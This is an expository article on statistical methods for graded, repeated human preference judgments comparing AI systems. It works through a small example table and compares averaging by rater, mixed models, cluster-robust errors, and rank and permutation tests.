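# Statistical analysis of graded, repeated preference judgments in AI alignment studies

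## What graded, repeated preference judgments look like

A graded preference judgment is one person's answer, on an ordered scale with a middle point, to the question of which of two responses is better and by how much. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, collect these judgments to learn whether people prefer one language model's answers to another's. Developers also use them as training data. The person who judges is the *rater*: often a crowd worker, sometimes a specialist such as a teacher or a programmer. An *item* is one prompt (the request that a user types) together with the two responses the rater compares. The usual scale has seven grades, which researchers store as numbers:

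| −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | A better | A slightly better | about the same | B slightly better | B better | B much better |

Judgments count as repeated when each rater gives many of them, on different items.

The format is older than chatbots. An annex to *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), a telephone standard from the International Telecommunication Union, describes a procedure called Comparison Category Rating. Meta used the seven grades above to compare language models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Other scales are coarser. In MultiPref, a public dataset described in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), raters mark the better response as either significantly or slightly better.

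*LearnLM* (2024), a Google study that compared AI tutors, is a complete example of this kind of study. Educators played students and held a conversation with each of two tutors. More than 200 other teaching experts then read pairs of these conversations. For each pair, they used the seven-grade scale to answer five questions, such as which tutor had demonstrated better tutoring. Each expert assessed each tutor several times, and about three experts reviewed each pair.

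### Rating one response or comparing two

A researcher could instead show one response at a time and ask for a mark out of five. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark each of two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, then compare them. The comparisons followed the difference in marks closely, with a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). But when two responses had the same mark, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The marks and comparisons probably agree more closely than they would if separate groups had supplied them, because the annotators gave both as part of one task.

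Comparing two responses also removes the effect of a rater's overall strictness. If a rater marks everything one point lower, the difference between the two responses stays the same. But the grade doesn't show how good either response is on its own. A grade of +3 may separate an excellent answer from a mediocre one, or a mediocre answer from a useless one.

Comparing replies does not suit every quality. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) considered comparison for judging whether a reply in a conversation was reasonable, but after a pilot study chose a yes-or-no rating of each reply instead. It concluded that if people think of a reply as simply reasonable or not, making them choose between two reasonable replies adds noise and lowers agreement. This argument is good for reasonableness but weaker for helpfulness or quality of teaching, which come in degrees.

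Whether a comparison scale includes a middle grade affects the resulting numbers. Wang and colleagues left out 0 to stop raters from staying neutral, but when they averaged the three most similar grades for each item and rounded, 22% of items came out as 0 because annotators had leaned in opposite directions. A zero in averaged data can therefore mean mild disagreement between raters, rather than no difference worth reporting, which is what a zero from a single rater means.

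Raters can also show *side bias*, a tendency to favour the response in one position whatever its content. In the same data, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much of this gap came from side bias, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Researchers usually guard against side bias by randomising the order, as the *LearnLM* team did, and then recoding every grade so that a positive number always means a preference for the same system.

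### A study as a table

After that recoding, a study becomes a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. In this invented example, which is small enough to check by hand, six raters (R1 to R6) compare system A with system B on four prompts (P1 to P4). Each prompt has one pair of responses, so each prompt is one item.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
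| R1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| R2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.25 |
| R3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| R4 | 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −0.25 |
| R5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| R6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| **Item's mean** | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −1.00 | **0.71** |

The mean of all 24 grades is 0.71 in favour of B, a little short of "slightly better".

This table has a *crossed design*, meaning that several raters judge the same items, so each judgment belongs both to a rater and to an item. It is fully crossed, with no empty cells, which is rare in large studies. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses one fully crossed dataset, DICES, in which all 123 raters labelled each of 350 conversations with an AI for safety. It also uses a set of social media comments annotated in batches of 20, with the same raters labelling every comment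 in a batch, a common arrangement in crowd work. That design is crossed within each batch, but a rater who works on one batch provides no labels for the others.

Preference data are usually sparser still. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 items, each judged by four of 227 annotators. That averages about 184 judgments per annotator, and each item has no judgment from the other 223 annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators for 40,476 items, with three to five annotators per item.

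In a *nested design*, each rater judges items that no other rater judges, so differences between raters cannot be separated from differences between items. Suppose that R1 had judged only P1, and R4 only P4. Their grades would be 3 and −2, with no way to tell how much of the five-grade gap came from the raters and how much from the items. In the full table, R1 grades P4 four lower than P1, and R4 grades P4 one lower than R1 does, so four grades of the gap come from the items and one from the raters. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which deals with reviewers who score recordings of an AI agent, therefore concludes that a fraction of every batch should go to two raters.

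### Why these tables are hard to analyse

The grades have an order but no known spacing. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classes a plain choice between model A and model B as *nominal* data, meaning categories without an order, and ratings such as "good, fair, poor" as *ordinal*. Graded preferences are also ordinal. "Better" ranks above "slightly better", but the step between them may not be as large as the step from "better" to "much better". Scoring the grades from −3 to +3 treats these steps as equal.

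A common model assumes that each grade reflects a *latent preference*, a continuous strength of feeling that nobody observes. The rater moves to the next grade when the feeling passes a cut point, or *threshold*. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. The lecture slides *Ordinal Models* estimate them for festivalgoers who rated their mood on six grades, assuming that latent mood follows a bell curve. The second grade covers 0.40 standard deviations of latent mood and the fifth covers 1.60, four times as much. Researchers disagree about whether such uneven spacing seriously distorts results when analysts simply average the grades.

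Thresholds may also differ between groups of raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings from one vendor's annotators clustered around "better" on either side of the scale, while those from another vendor's stayed near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor had trained its annotators, openly or tacitly, to give strong judgments, but they add that the second vendor's prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality.

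Judgments by the same rater also resemble each other. In the example, R3 gives the highest grade on every prompt, or ties for it, and R4 gives the lowest or ties for it. Such differences can be large. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, everything that changed in the agent's work from one fortnight to the next explained 1.4% of the variance in its scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised that to 16.2%. Reviewers disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all about events, such as whether the video froze. A graded preference is also a matter of degree. However, those reviewers scored one recording at a time, and part of their strictness would cancel in a comparison. A preference for short answers or a tendency to give extreme grades would remain. Elangovan and colleagues argue that variation between people is sometimes a legitimate finding rather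 than an error.

Judgments of the same item also resemble each other. In the example, all six raters prefer B on P1, and none prefers it on P4. Differences between prompts account for 78% of the variance in the 24 grades, differences between raters for 18%, and everything else for 4%.

Statisticians describe both kinds of resemblance with *random effects*. A random effect is a deviation that belongs to one rater or one item, and that the analyst treats as a draw from a population of raters or items. In its simplest form:

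grade = overall mean + rater's deviation + item's deviation + remainder

For R3 on P4, the observed averages give 0.71 + 0.79 − 1.71 = −0.21. The actual grade was 0, so the remainder is 0.21. Deviations that move all of a rater's or an item's grades up or down together are *random intercepts*. A *random slope* lets the differences between the systems under comparison vary by rater or item. An analyst who treats rater and item deviations as draws from a population assumes that other raters and prompts exist, that the study happened to sample these ones, and that a repeat of the study would sample different ones.

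### Is B preferred?

That depends on the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, including the population of raters and prompts it refers to. If the question concerns only these six people and these four prompts, the average grade is 0.71 and no inference is needed. The estimand might instead be the average grade that raters of this kind would give on these four prompts, or on any prompt that users might type. It could also be how often B wins, rather than an average grade. B wins 14 of the 24 judgments, A wins five, and five are even. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts only "better" and "much better" as wins, and under that rule B wins seven, A wins two, and 15 are undecided.

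When an estimand extends beyond the data in the table, the analyst has to account for random variation in the draws. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new draws. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, constructed so that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. A significance test starts from the *null hypothesis*, here that neither system is preferred, and gives a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

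The *false-positive rate* of such a test is how often it finds a difference when there is none, which should be 5% under the usual convention. Its *power* is how often it detects a real difference of a given size. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, imagine a population in which 65% of people prefer system B. A study that asks 100 of them will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time. A study that asks 25 will find one about 30% of the time, and the studies that do find one tend to exaggerate its size.

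Both rates depend on whether the analyst has counted the evidence correctly. If each rater in the example had given the same grade four times, the table would still have 24 cells but only six pieces of information, and a test that treated the cells as independent would find differences far too often. The *LearnLM* team gave this as its reason for using random effects. Pandita and colleagues measured this problem by simulation on DICES. They compared a model that reproduced the raters' labels with one whose labels they had partly scrambled, and repeatedly resampled the data. When they kept each sampled rater's labels together across conversations, 5,000 labels gave a p-value of 0.045 for the difference in accuracy. Drawing raters afresh for every conversation, as if no rater had judged more than one, lowered the p-value to 0.019, which made the same data look like stronger evidence.

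Reasonable analyses of the six-by-four table disagree about whether B is preferred. An analyst who treats the raters as a sample and the four prompts as fixed can find a significant preference for B. An analyst who treats the prompts as a sample too cannot, because there are only four and one of them goes firmly against B.

Common practice does not settle how to analyse graded comparisons. Google's tutoring researchers used three methods within a year. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) used a signed-rank test, which replaces the sizes of the grades with their rank order. *LearnLM* estimated an average grade, with random effects for participants and scenarios. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), in which 206 experts made 4,306 assessments of 1,333 match-ups, reported win rates without ties and ratings that place the systems on a common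 scale based on their wins and losses.

Analysts take four main approaches to such data. Some average each participant's scores and test whether the averages centre on zero, which requires treating the grades as numbers but gives a calculation anyone can check. Others prefer rank tests and permutation tests, which use the order of the grades or reshuffled versions of the data and so need fewer assumptions about how grades are distributed. A third group uses ordinal mixed models to estimate the thresholds between grades, together with random effects for raters and items. A fourth uses item response and paired-comparison models to estimate details such as how severe each rater is or how strong each system is against its rivals. These analysts disagree largely about how much to assume about the unseen preference behind a grade, and about whether the prompts in a study are its whole subject or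 a sample of something larger.

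## Averaging each participant's scores

The simplest of the four approaches reduces the 24 grades in the six-by-four example to six rater means, ranging from −0.25 for R4 to 1.50 for R3. Researchers usually test whether such means centre on zero with a t-test, which assumes independent observations. Although grades from the same rater are not independent, the means of different raters are, provided the raters worked separately on the same items, no matter how closely each rater's own grades resemble one another.

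A little algebra shows why. Suppose that k raters each grade the same n items, that the raters' underlying leanings have variance V, and that the remaining noise in a single grade has variance E. For that fixed set of items, the variance of the overall mean is

V/k + E/(k × n)

The raters' individual means have variance V + E/n, and dividing that by k gives the same expression. The spread of the means therefore includes both sources of error in the right proportions, so the analyst doesn't have to separate them. An analyst who treats all the grades as independent divides V by k × n instead of by k, as if every grade came from a different person.

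### Pooling and averaging the example

A t statistic is the mean divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the count. The 24 grades have a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 1.46. Pooling them gives a standard error of 0.298 and t(23) = 2.38, with a p-value of about 0.03. The 23 is the degrees of freedom, here one less than the count. With fewer degrees of freedom, t must be larger to reach significance.

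The six rater means also average 0.71, but their standard deviation is 0.66. Their standard error is 0.269, which gives t(5) = 2.63 and a p-value of about 0.047. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 1.40, or from almost no preference to about halfway between "slightly better" and "better".

Averaging lowered the standard error here, although pooling is usually expected to make evidence look too strong. The pooled test contains two mistakes that partly cancel. It treats the 24 observations from six raters as independent, which shrinks the standard error. It also treats the large differences between prompts as noise, which inflates it. Those differences don't affect the comparison of rater means, because every rater judged the same four prompts. If the analyst corrects only the second mistake, by giving each prompt its own average in a regression, the standard error drops to 0.150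 and the result is t(20) = 4.71, with a p-value of about 0.0001. This result overstates the evidence because the regression still treats the 24 observations as independent.

### What simplicity buys

Averaging gives a result in scale points, so anyone who has seen the rating form can interpret it, and anyone with a spreadsheet can check it. The calculation always gives a result, while more elaborate methods sometimes fail to. These advantages are useful in a field where many studies report no significance test. Card and colleagues reviewed 97 human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference and found a significance test in only 24% of them.

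The strongest defence of averaging comes from neuroscience, where one animal or person typically supplies many measurements. In *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, McNabb and Murayama (2021) compared averaging with multilevel models (also called random-effects models). The two methods are mathematically equivalent when every participant supplies the same number of measurements. In one simulated dataset with 12 participants and 10 measurements from each, both methods gave t(11) = 2.51.

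Aarts, Verhage and colleagues reported in 2014 that averaging could reduce a study's power by 40%, which helped convince researchers that it wastes data. McNabb and Murayama traced the figure to the test used for the multilevel model, which is too lenient when there are few participants. The model detected more real effects because this test gave more significant results whether or not an effect was real. The 40% was also a relative reduction, so on the same measure a drop in power from 8% to 7% is a 12.5% loss.

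### Whether the grades can be averaged at all

An average of ordinal grades depends on the numbers the researcher assigned to them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in 1946 that this rules out means for ordinal data, because any numbers in the right order would record the same observations equally well. In the example, scoring "much better" as 5 instead of 3 leaves the raters' answers unchanged, but the test on rater means becomes t(5) = 2.57, and the p-value moves from just under 0.05 to just over it.

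Defenders of averaging give two conflicting replies. One comes from Carifio and Perla (2008), in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*. A Likert scale is a set of related survey questions with graded answers, and they argue that a total over at least eight such questions behaves like a measurement with equal steps, even if each question alone does not. They also cite simulations in which the F-test, a close relative of the t-test, gave accurate results unless its assumptions failed badly. But they say researchers should only very rarely analyse a single question on its own.

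A rater's mean over many items only loosely resembles a Likert total. The questions in a Likert scale are meant to measure one attitude, whereas ratings on different prompts can go in opposite directions, as they do for P1 and P4. This weakens the case for assuming that preference studies have the same protection.

Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, rejects the argument from sums because adding up ordinal answers may bring their distribution closer to a bell curve but does not show whether the steps between grades are equal. Williams still permits the t-test, because its assumptions concern how errors are distributed and do not include equal steps. Stevens wanted results that hold under every permissible coding, but a researcher who has chosen one coding may not care about the others.

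This second defence seems sounder, provided the researcher fixed the coding before seeing the data. But the test then concerns the average of the assigned numbers, and anyone who reads 0.71 as a strength of feeling is still assuming equal steps. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, a simulation study, found that tests on the raw numbers had clear advantages over rank-based alternatives and lost only a modest amount of power compared with continuous measurements. Whether comparing means ever identifies the wrong winner is a separate empirical question.

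### What averaging discards

Averaging discards the number of grades behind each of the six means. Suppose that R4 had stopped after P1, omitting three grades, none of which favoured B. R4's mean would be 2 instead of −0.25, the highest of the six rather than the lowest. The overall mean would rise to 1.08 and the test would give t(5) = 4.11 (p ≈ 0.009), making the case for B much stronger.

The other five raters average 2.6 on P1, so R4's grade of 2 is low for that prompt, and adjusting for this puts R4's mean near 0.3. A model with a term for each prompt makes this adjustment, but a plain average cannot. Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data*, object more generally that averaging gives too much weight to people who supplied little data. McNabb and Murayama found that moderately unequal counts made little difference,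 but their simulated data had no items that everybody grades highly.

Averaging also discards the spread of each rater's grades. A rater who answers 1, 1, 0, 0 counts the same as one who answers 3, 3, −2, −2. Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, point out that this reduces statistical power, and recommend giving more weight to people whose averages are more precise. Such weighting needs care with preference data. In the example, weighting each mean by the inverse of that rater's variance raises the estimate from 0.71 to 0.82, because R2 and R4, who like B least, have the widest-ranging grades. Most of that range comes from differences between the prompts, so the weighting would penalise these two raters for telling the prompts apart.

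Averaging also leaves some noise in the differences between raters. The six means have a variance of 0.44, of which about 0.04 is noise that remains because each mean averages only four grades. Bloom and colleagues note that analysts who treat the spread of the means as the spread of people's real preferences will overestimate how much those preferences vary. The error is small here but would grow with fewer grades per rater. The averages entirely remove variation between prompts, so the test supports a conclusion about these four prompts only. McNabb and Murayama themselves exclude designs in which both raters and items are random and crossed.

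### Linear mixed models and cluster-robust errors

A linear mixed model uses every individual grade but still treats the grades as numbers. The simplest version for comparison data has a random intercept for each rater but none for each item, so differences between items become part of the residual error.

Software estimates the variance between raters and the residual variance, then uses both to compute the standard error. When every rater gives the same number of grades, this should reproduce the t-test on rater means, but in the example it does not. Grades from the same rater have a variance of 2.24 around that rater's mean, mostly because of the prompts, and that alone would give means of four grades a variance of 0.56. The actual means vary less than that, so the software estimates the variance between raters as zero and returns the pooled result, t = 2.38.

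Statisticians call this a *singular fit*. In McNabb and Murayama's simulations of small samples, it occurred in over 20% of models when differences between participants made up a tenth of the variance, and in fewer than 0.7% when they made up half. Bloom and colleagues reply that Bayesian versions of the same models, which combine the data with prior assumptions about plausible variances, largely avoid the problem. In the example, a simpler fix is to add a term for each prompt. This removes the prompt differences from the remainder, raises the estimated variance between raters from zero to 0.40, and brings the model back into agreement with the rater means.

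Another option is to use *cluster-robust standard errors*. The analyst fits an ordinary regression, then adds up each rater's errors before squaring the total, so that errors in the same direction reinforce each other. This allows for any pattern of correlation within a rater without having to model it. In the example, the standard error is again 0.269 with a standard correction for the number of raters. Without the correction it is 0.246, and using the normal distribution instead of the t distribution as well would give a p-value of 0.004. The method therefore requires either many raters or a careful adjustment for having few.

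All these analyses estimate the same preference for B, 0.71 points:

| Analysis | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 24 grades | 0.298 | 2.38 | 0.026 |
| Pool, with a term for each prompt | 0.150 | 4.71 | 0.0001 |
| Average by rater | 0.269 | 2.63 | 0.047 |
| Mixed model, rater deviations only | 0.298 | 2.38 | 0.026 |
| Mixed model, rater deviations and a term for each prompt | 0.269 | 2.63 | 0.047 |
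| Cluster-robust by rater, corrected | 0.269 | 2.63 | 0.047 |

### PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what a mixed model can add and what it can leave out. The study invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person tried four systems without knowing which was which: a standard Llama model, the same model fine-tuned on everybody's earlier ratings, a version fine-tuned to learn each person's own tastes as well, and a system whose instructions included a written description of the user.

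Participants worked through four subject areas, such as personal values and emotional wellbeing. In each area they typed one opening request, talked to all four systems side by side for at least two minutes, and placed each conversation on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers stored as 0 to 100. That makes 16 ratings per person and 8,460 in the analysis. These are ratings of single conversations, so the comparison between systems happens in the model:

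rating = baseline + system + subject area + penalty for failed replies + participant's deviation + remainder

The standard model's baseline was 57.8 points. The personalised model scored 5.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.1), the model tuned on pooled ratings scored 4.3 higher (3.0 to 5.7), and the model with a written user description scored 3.6 lower (2.3 to 4.9). Differences between participants accounted for 23% of the variance that these effects did not explain.

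In a study of graded comparisons, a rater's random intercept describes how far that rater leans towards B. In PRISM-X it describes only how generously a person scores, and the model has no random slope for differences in how much people prefer one system to another. Card and colleagues describe a fuller model for ratings, with intercepts and slopes for both raters and items.

Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, found that ignoring differences between participants in the size of an effect produces too many false positives, even when those differences are small. PRISM-X also has no term for the opening request that four ratings share, but that omission has the opposite effect. It makes the standard errors too large, because the residual includes some variation that cancels when systems are compared.

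Neither omission is likely to change the conclusion for the comparisons with the standard model, because those estimates are five to nine times their standard errors. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is less certain, at 1.46 points with a standard error of 0.68 and a p-value of 0.031. That standard error is almost exactly what 2,120 independent ratings of each system would give, but the ratings came from 530 people. A rough calculation from the published variances suggests that the p-value would rise above 0.05 if the true difference varied between people with a standard deviation of about eight points.

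The gap also depends on how technical failures are handled, since they affected the model tuned on pooled ratings most often. When Kirk and colleagues dropped the failed conversations instead of adjusting for them, the two models' advantages over the standard one differed by only 0.9 points, which was not significant given a standard error of about 0.7.

Averaging would handle the missing slope without any modelling. For each participant, the analyst would subtract the mean rating of one fine-tuned model from that of the other, then run a t-test on the 530 differences. Clustering the standard errors by participant would serve the same purpose. Kirk and colleagues did this for another measure, participants' favourite among the four opening replies. The p-value for the gap between the fine-tuned models on that measure was 0.045, or 0.054 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

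## Rank tests and permutation tests

The t-test on the six rater means gave a p-value of 0.047, but it assumes that raters' means follow a bell curve, and six means are too few to check this. Rank tests and permutation tests do not need that assumption. They list every result that chance could have produced under the null hypothesis and count how many are at least as extreme as the real one. The resulting p-value is exact however few raters there are. Some of these tests also use only the order of the grades, so the steps between grades need not be equal.

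### Four tests on six raters

The *sign test* uses only the direction of each rater's mean. Five of the six means favour B and one favours A. If each rater were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, all 64 possible patterns of six directions would be equally likely. Seven of those patterns have at least five means favouring B and another seven have at least five favouring A, so the p-value is 14/64, or about 0.22.

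The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also takes account of how far each mean lies from zero:

1. Ignore the signs and rank the means by size. R2 and R4 tie at 0.25 and share rank 1.5. R6 gets rank 3, R1 rank 4, R5 rank 5 and R3 rank 6.
2. Restore the signs and add up the ranks on the negative side. Only R4 is negative, so the total is 1.5.
3. Count the sign patterns with a negative total of 1.5 or less. There are three: no rater negative, only R4 negative, or only R2 negative.

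Three mirror-image patterns are equally extreme in A's favour, so the p-value is 6/64, or about 0.09.

A *sign-flip permutation test* skips the ranking. If raters had no overall preference, R1's mean of 1.00 could as easily have been −1.00. The analyst therefore recalculates the overall mean for all 64 combinations of signs. It is at least 0.71 in three combinations and at most −0.71 in another three, so the p-value is again 6/64. With 30 raters there are over a billion combinations, so software uses a random sample of them.

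The *Friedman test* compares several conditions by ranking them within each rater and adding up the ranks. With only two systems it is equivalent to the sign test, and its exact p-value is 14/64, or about 0.22. The approximation that software often uses gives 0.10, less than half the exact figure. The test is more useful for testing whether the preference for B depends on the prompt. Ranking each rater's four grades gives totals of 24, 17, 13 and 6 for P1 to P4. If the prompts did not differ, each total would average 15. The approximate p-value is 0.0005.

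| Test on the six rater means | What it uses | p |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | sizes, and a bell curve | 0.047 |
| Sign-flip | sizes | 0.094 |
| Signed-rank | signs, and the rank order of sizes | 0.094 |
| Sign test, or Friedman with two systems | signs | 0.219 |

The smallest p-value six raters can give in the last three rows is 2/64, or 0.03, which requires all six to lean the same way. If even one leans the other way, however slightly, the result cannot be significant at the 0.05 level. Five raters can never produce a significant result, because their smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. The t-test gets below 0.05 here only because it assumes a normal distribution, which adds information that is not in the six raters' data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software package that favours nonparametric methods but reports no statistics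 for fewer than 15 observations.

### Nonparametric tests still need independence

A test is *nonparametric* if it doesn't assume that the data follow a particular family of distributions, such as the bell curve. It may still assume that observations are independent. The coin argument, for example, fails if the flips are linked, as four grades from one rater tend to be.

Running the signed-rank test on all 24 grades, as if 24 people had given them, lowers the p-value from 0.094 to 0.037. The sign test's p-value falls from 0.22 to 0.064. The error can be much larger. If five raters had chosen B on every prompt and one had always chosen A, the sign test would be run on 20 wins for B and 4 for A, giving a p-value of 0.0015.

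Jiang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*, warn about this problem and describe a version of the signed-rank test that avoids it. The analyst ranks all the nonzero grades by size, adds up the signed ranks for each rater, and then flips the sign of each rater's whole total. In the example the totals are 23.5, 5.5, 37, −5.5, 29 and 13.5, and the p-value returns to 6/64. Like the t-test on rater means, this version treats the four prompts as fixed. If the prompts are a sample, the test can produce false positives.

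### Assumptions about spacing

Many researchers choose the signed-rank test because their data are ordinal, but the test subtracts one score from another before ranking the differences, as Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*. If one person raises their mark from 1 to 3 and another lowers theirs from 5 to 4, the test gives the first change the higher rank, although an ordinal scale doesn't establish that it is bigger.

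This objection only partly applies to graded comparisons, because the rater has already compared the two responses. For single grades, the signed-rank test requires only a symmetric scale, on which "slightly better" is as strong a preference for A as for B, and likewise for the other grades. But the spacing between grades matters again when the analyst averages each rater's grades. A rater who answers 3, −1, −1, −1 has a mean of zero, but if "much better" were scored as 5 instead of 3, the mean would favor B. Even a sign test on rater means therefore depends on the spacing. An analyst can avoid this by using each rater's wins minus losses, but this ignores the strength of the grades.

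The problem happens not to affect the six-by-four table, where any symmetric scoring that keeps the grades in order leaves the p-values at 6/64 and 14/64. Rescoring "much better" as 5, however, raised the t-test's p-value above 0.05.

In *Ordinal data* (2025), the statistician Thomas Lumley argues that even tests which rank the raw data are not truly ordinal, because they do arithmetic on the ranks. Ranking replaces the researcher's spacing with one that depends on how common each grade is. Among the 19 nonzero grades in the example, "slightly better" gets rank 5.5, "better" gets 13.5 and "much better" gets 18, so moving from "slightly better" to "better" counts for nearly twice as much as moving from "better" to "much better". Nothing suggests that this spacing is closer to what raters feel than the researcher's.

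### The aligned rank transform

The *aligned rank transform* extends rank tests to the many studies that vary two things at once, such as the system and the type of prompt. For each effect of interest, the analyst estimates all the other effects from averages, subtracts them from the data, ranks what is left and runs an analysis of variance (ANOVA, a test for differences between several means) on the ranks. The University of Washington's *ARTool* software made the method popular, and its developers say it keeps false positives at an appropriate rate.

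Tsandilas and Casiez dispute this in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*. The subtraction happens before the ranking, so it assumes that effects add up in equal steps, that scores are continuous and that every condition has the same variance. It can also reverse the order of the data. In one small example, a response of 0.4 gets a higher rank than a response of 0.8.

They also simulated 12 participants who used three techniques at four levels of difficulty and rated each on a five-grade scale, with no real differences between techniques or difficulty levels. The aligned rank transform gave p-values of 0.0011 for difficulty and 0.00016 for technique. Ordinary ANOVA gave 0.93 and 0.18, and the Friedman test gave 0.83 and 0.24. They found the same failure in larger simulations on scales with 5, 7 and 11 grades, and they conclude that researchers should stop using the aligned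 rank transform.

*An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests* (Elkin, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest recent evidence for the aligned rank transform. It introduces a corrected version for comparing pairs of conditions and tests it on 72,000 simulated datasets. The corrected version kept false positives under control and had more power than the t-test or the signed-rank test. But all six simulated distributions were continuous, so these results do not contradict the transform's failures on graded scales, and the case against using it for graded preferences looks decisive.

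### How researchers use these tests

Syiem and Velloso examined how researchers in human-computer interaction analyse ordinal data. They searched the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference, drew 100 papers at random and kept 94. They counted 362 uses of nonparametric tests and 165 of parametric tests, excluding statistical models and unspecified tests.

| Test | Uses | Assumes spacing, according to Syiem and Velloso |
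|---|---|---|
| Aligned rank transform, with follow-up contrasts | 93 | yes |
| Kruskal-Wallis (several separate groups) | 70 | no |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 61 | yes |
| Friedman | 56 | no |
| Paired t-test | 54 | yes |
| Repeated-measures ANOVA | 37 | yes |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum (two separate groups) | 34 | no |

By their count, 319 of the 527 tests assumed known spacing, including 154 nonparametric tests. Researchers often combined incompatible assumptions within one study. They most often followed a Friedman test, which does not assume known spacing, with a signed-rank test, which does.

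Syiem and Velloso also reanalysed two published studies. In one, Fitton and colleagues compared four ways of learning a puzzle in virtual reality and found no differences in workload using ANOVA. Syiem and Velloso found two differences using an ordinal model. People who watched an avatar of themselves solve the puzzle reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than those who solved it themselves.

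This is weak evidence that ANOVA had missed something. The reanalysis covered nine workload questions with three comparisons each, and Syiem and Velloso did not correct for multiple comparisons. One or two of the 27 p-values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance. A Kruskal-Wallis test of the difference in physical demand was not significant either.

In the other study, Chen and colleagues asked 30 people to try three ways of adjusting a screen during home exercise. Syiem and Velloso reproduced the Friedman p-values exactly but could not reproduce the significant signed-rank results that followed. They suspect that the two analyses used different settings, since Chen and colleagues did not specify whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons.

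### Circular results and trade-offs

Comparing three or more systems creates another problem. In *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* (2013), Lumley illustrates it with four dice that the statistician Bradley Efron devised:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0
- B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3
- C: 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2
- D: 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1

Four dice, A to D, can be numbered so that A beats B two times in three, and B beats C, C beats D and D beats A equally often. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test compares two groups by how often a random value from one exceeds a random value from the other. If the faces were ratings of four systems, the test could therefore rank each system above the next and the last above the first. Ranking the systems by average rating cannot produce such a cycle, and here it puts C highest, at 3.33, and A lowest, at 2.67.

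Such circles are probably rare when systems clearly differ. Lumley's *Another update on non-transitive dice* (2024) reports mathematicians' finding that when randomly generated dice had different averages, the winners almost always followed the order of the averages. When the averages were equal, knowing that A beat B and B beat C gave almost no information about whether A beat C. The risk is therefore greatest among closely matched systems, which are also the ones researchers most want to separate. Switching to averages does not fully solve the problem for direct comparisons, because raters may judge A against B, B against C and C against A by different standards, which can make the mean grades circular too.

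A more basic problem is how to weigh many small gains against a few large losses. Suppose B gives slightly better answers than A to most prompts and much worse answers to a few. A sign test favours B because it counts only the number of prompts on which each does better, while an average might favour A. In *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, Lumley argues that ordinal methods do not make weaker assumptions, because they either assume that no such trade-offs exist or settle them implicitly.

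Lumley accepts rank tests where an effect can go in only one direction. Wilcoxon introduced the method with a comparison of two fly sprays, and a better spray plausibly kills more flies consistently. Preferences between AI systems are less likely to meet this condition. The t-test has a similar weakness, as Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) show with invented data in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*. Among 100 Marines and 100 students asked how often they feel sad, more Marines answer "never" (40 against 5), but more also answer "always" (30 against 20). Both kinds of test indicate that students are sadder, but neither shows that the Marines are divided.

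### The case for permutation tests

Permutation tests can avoid several of these objections because they do not require ranks. A sign-flip test can use the average grade, so it addresses the same question as the t-test and weighs large and small preferences as the researcher scored them. Flipping the signs of all of a rater's grades together accounts for the dependence among them. The test also requires no model fitting, so a singular fit cannot occur.

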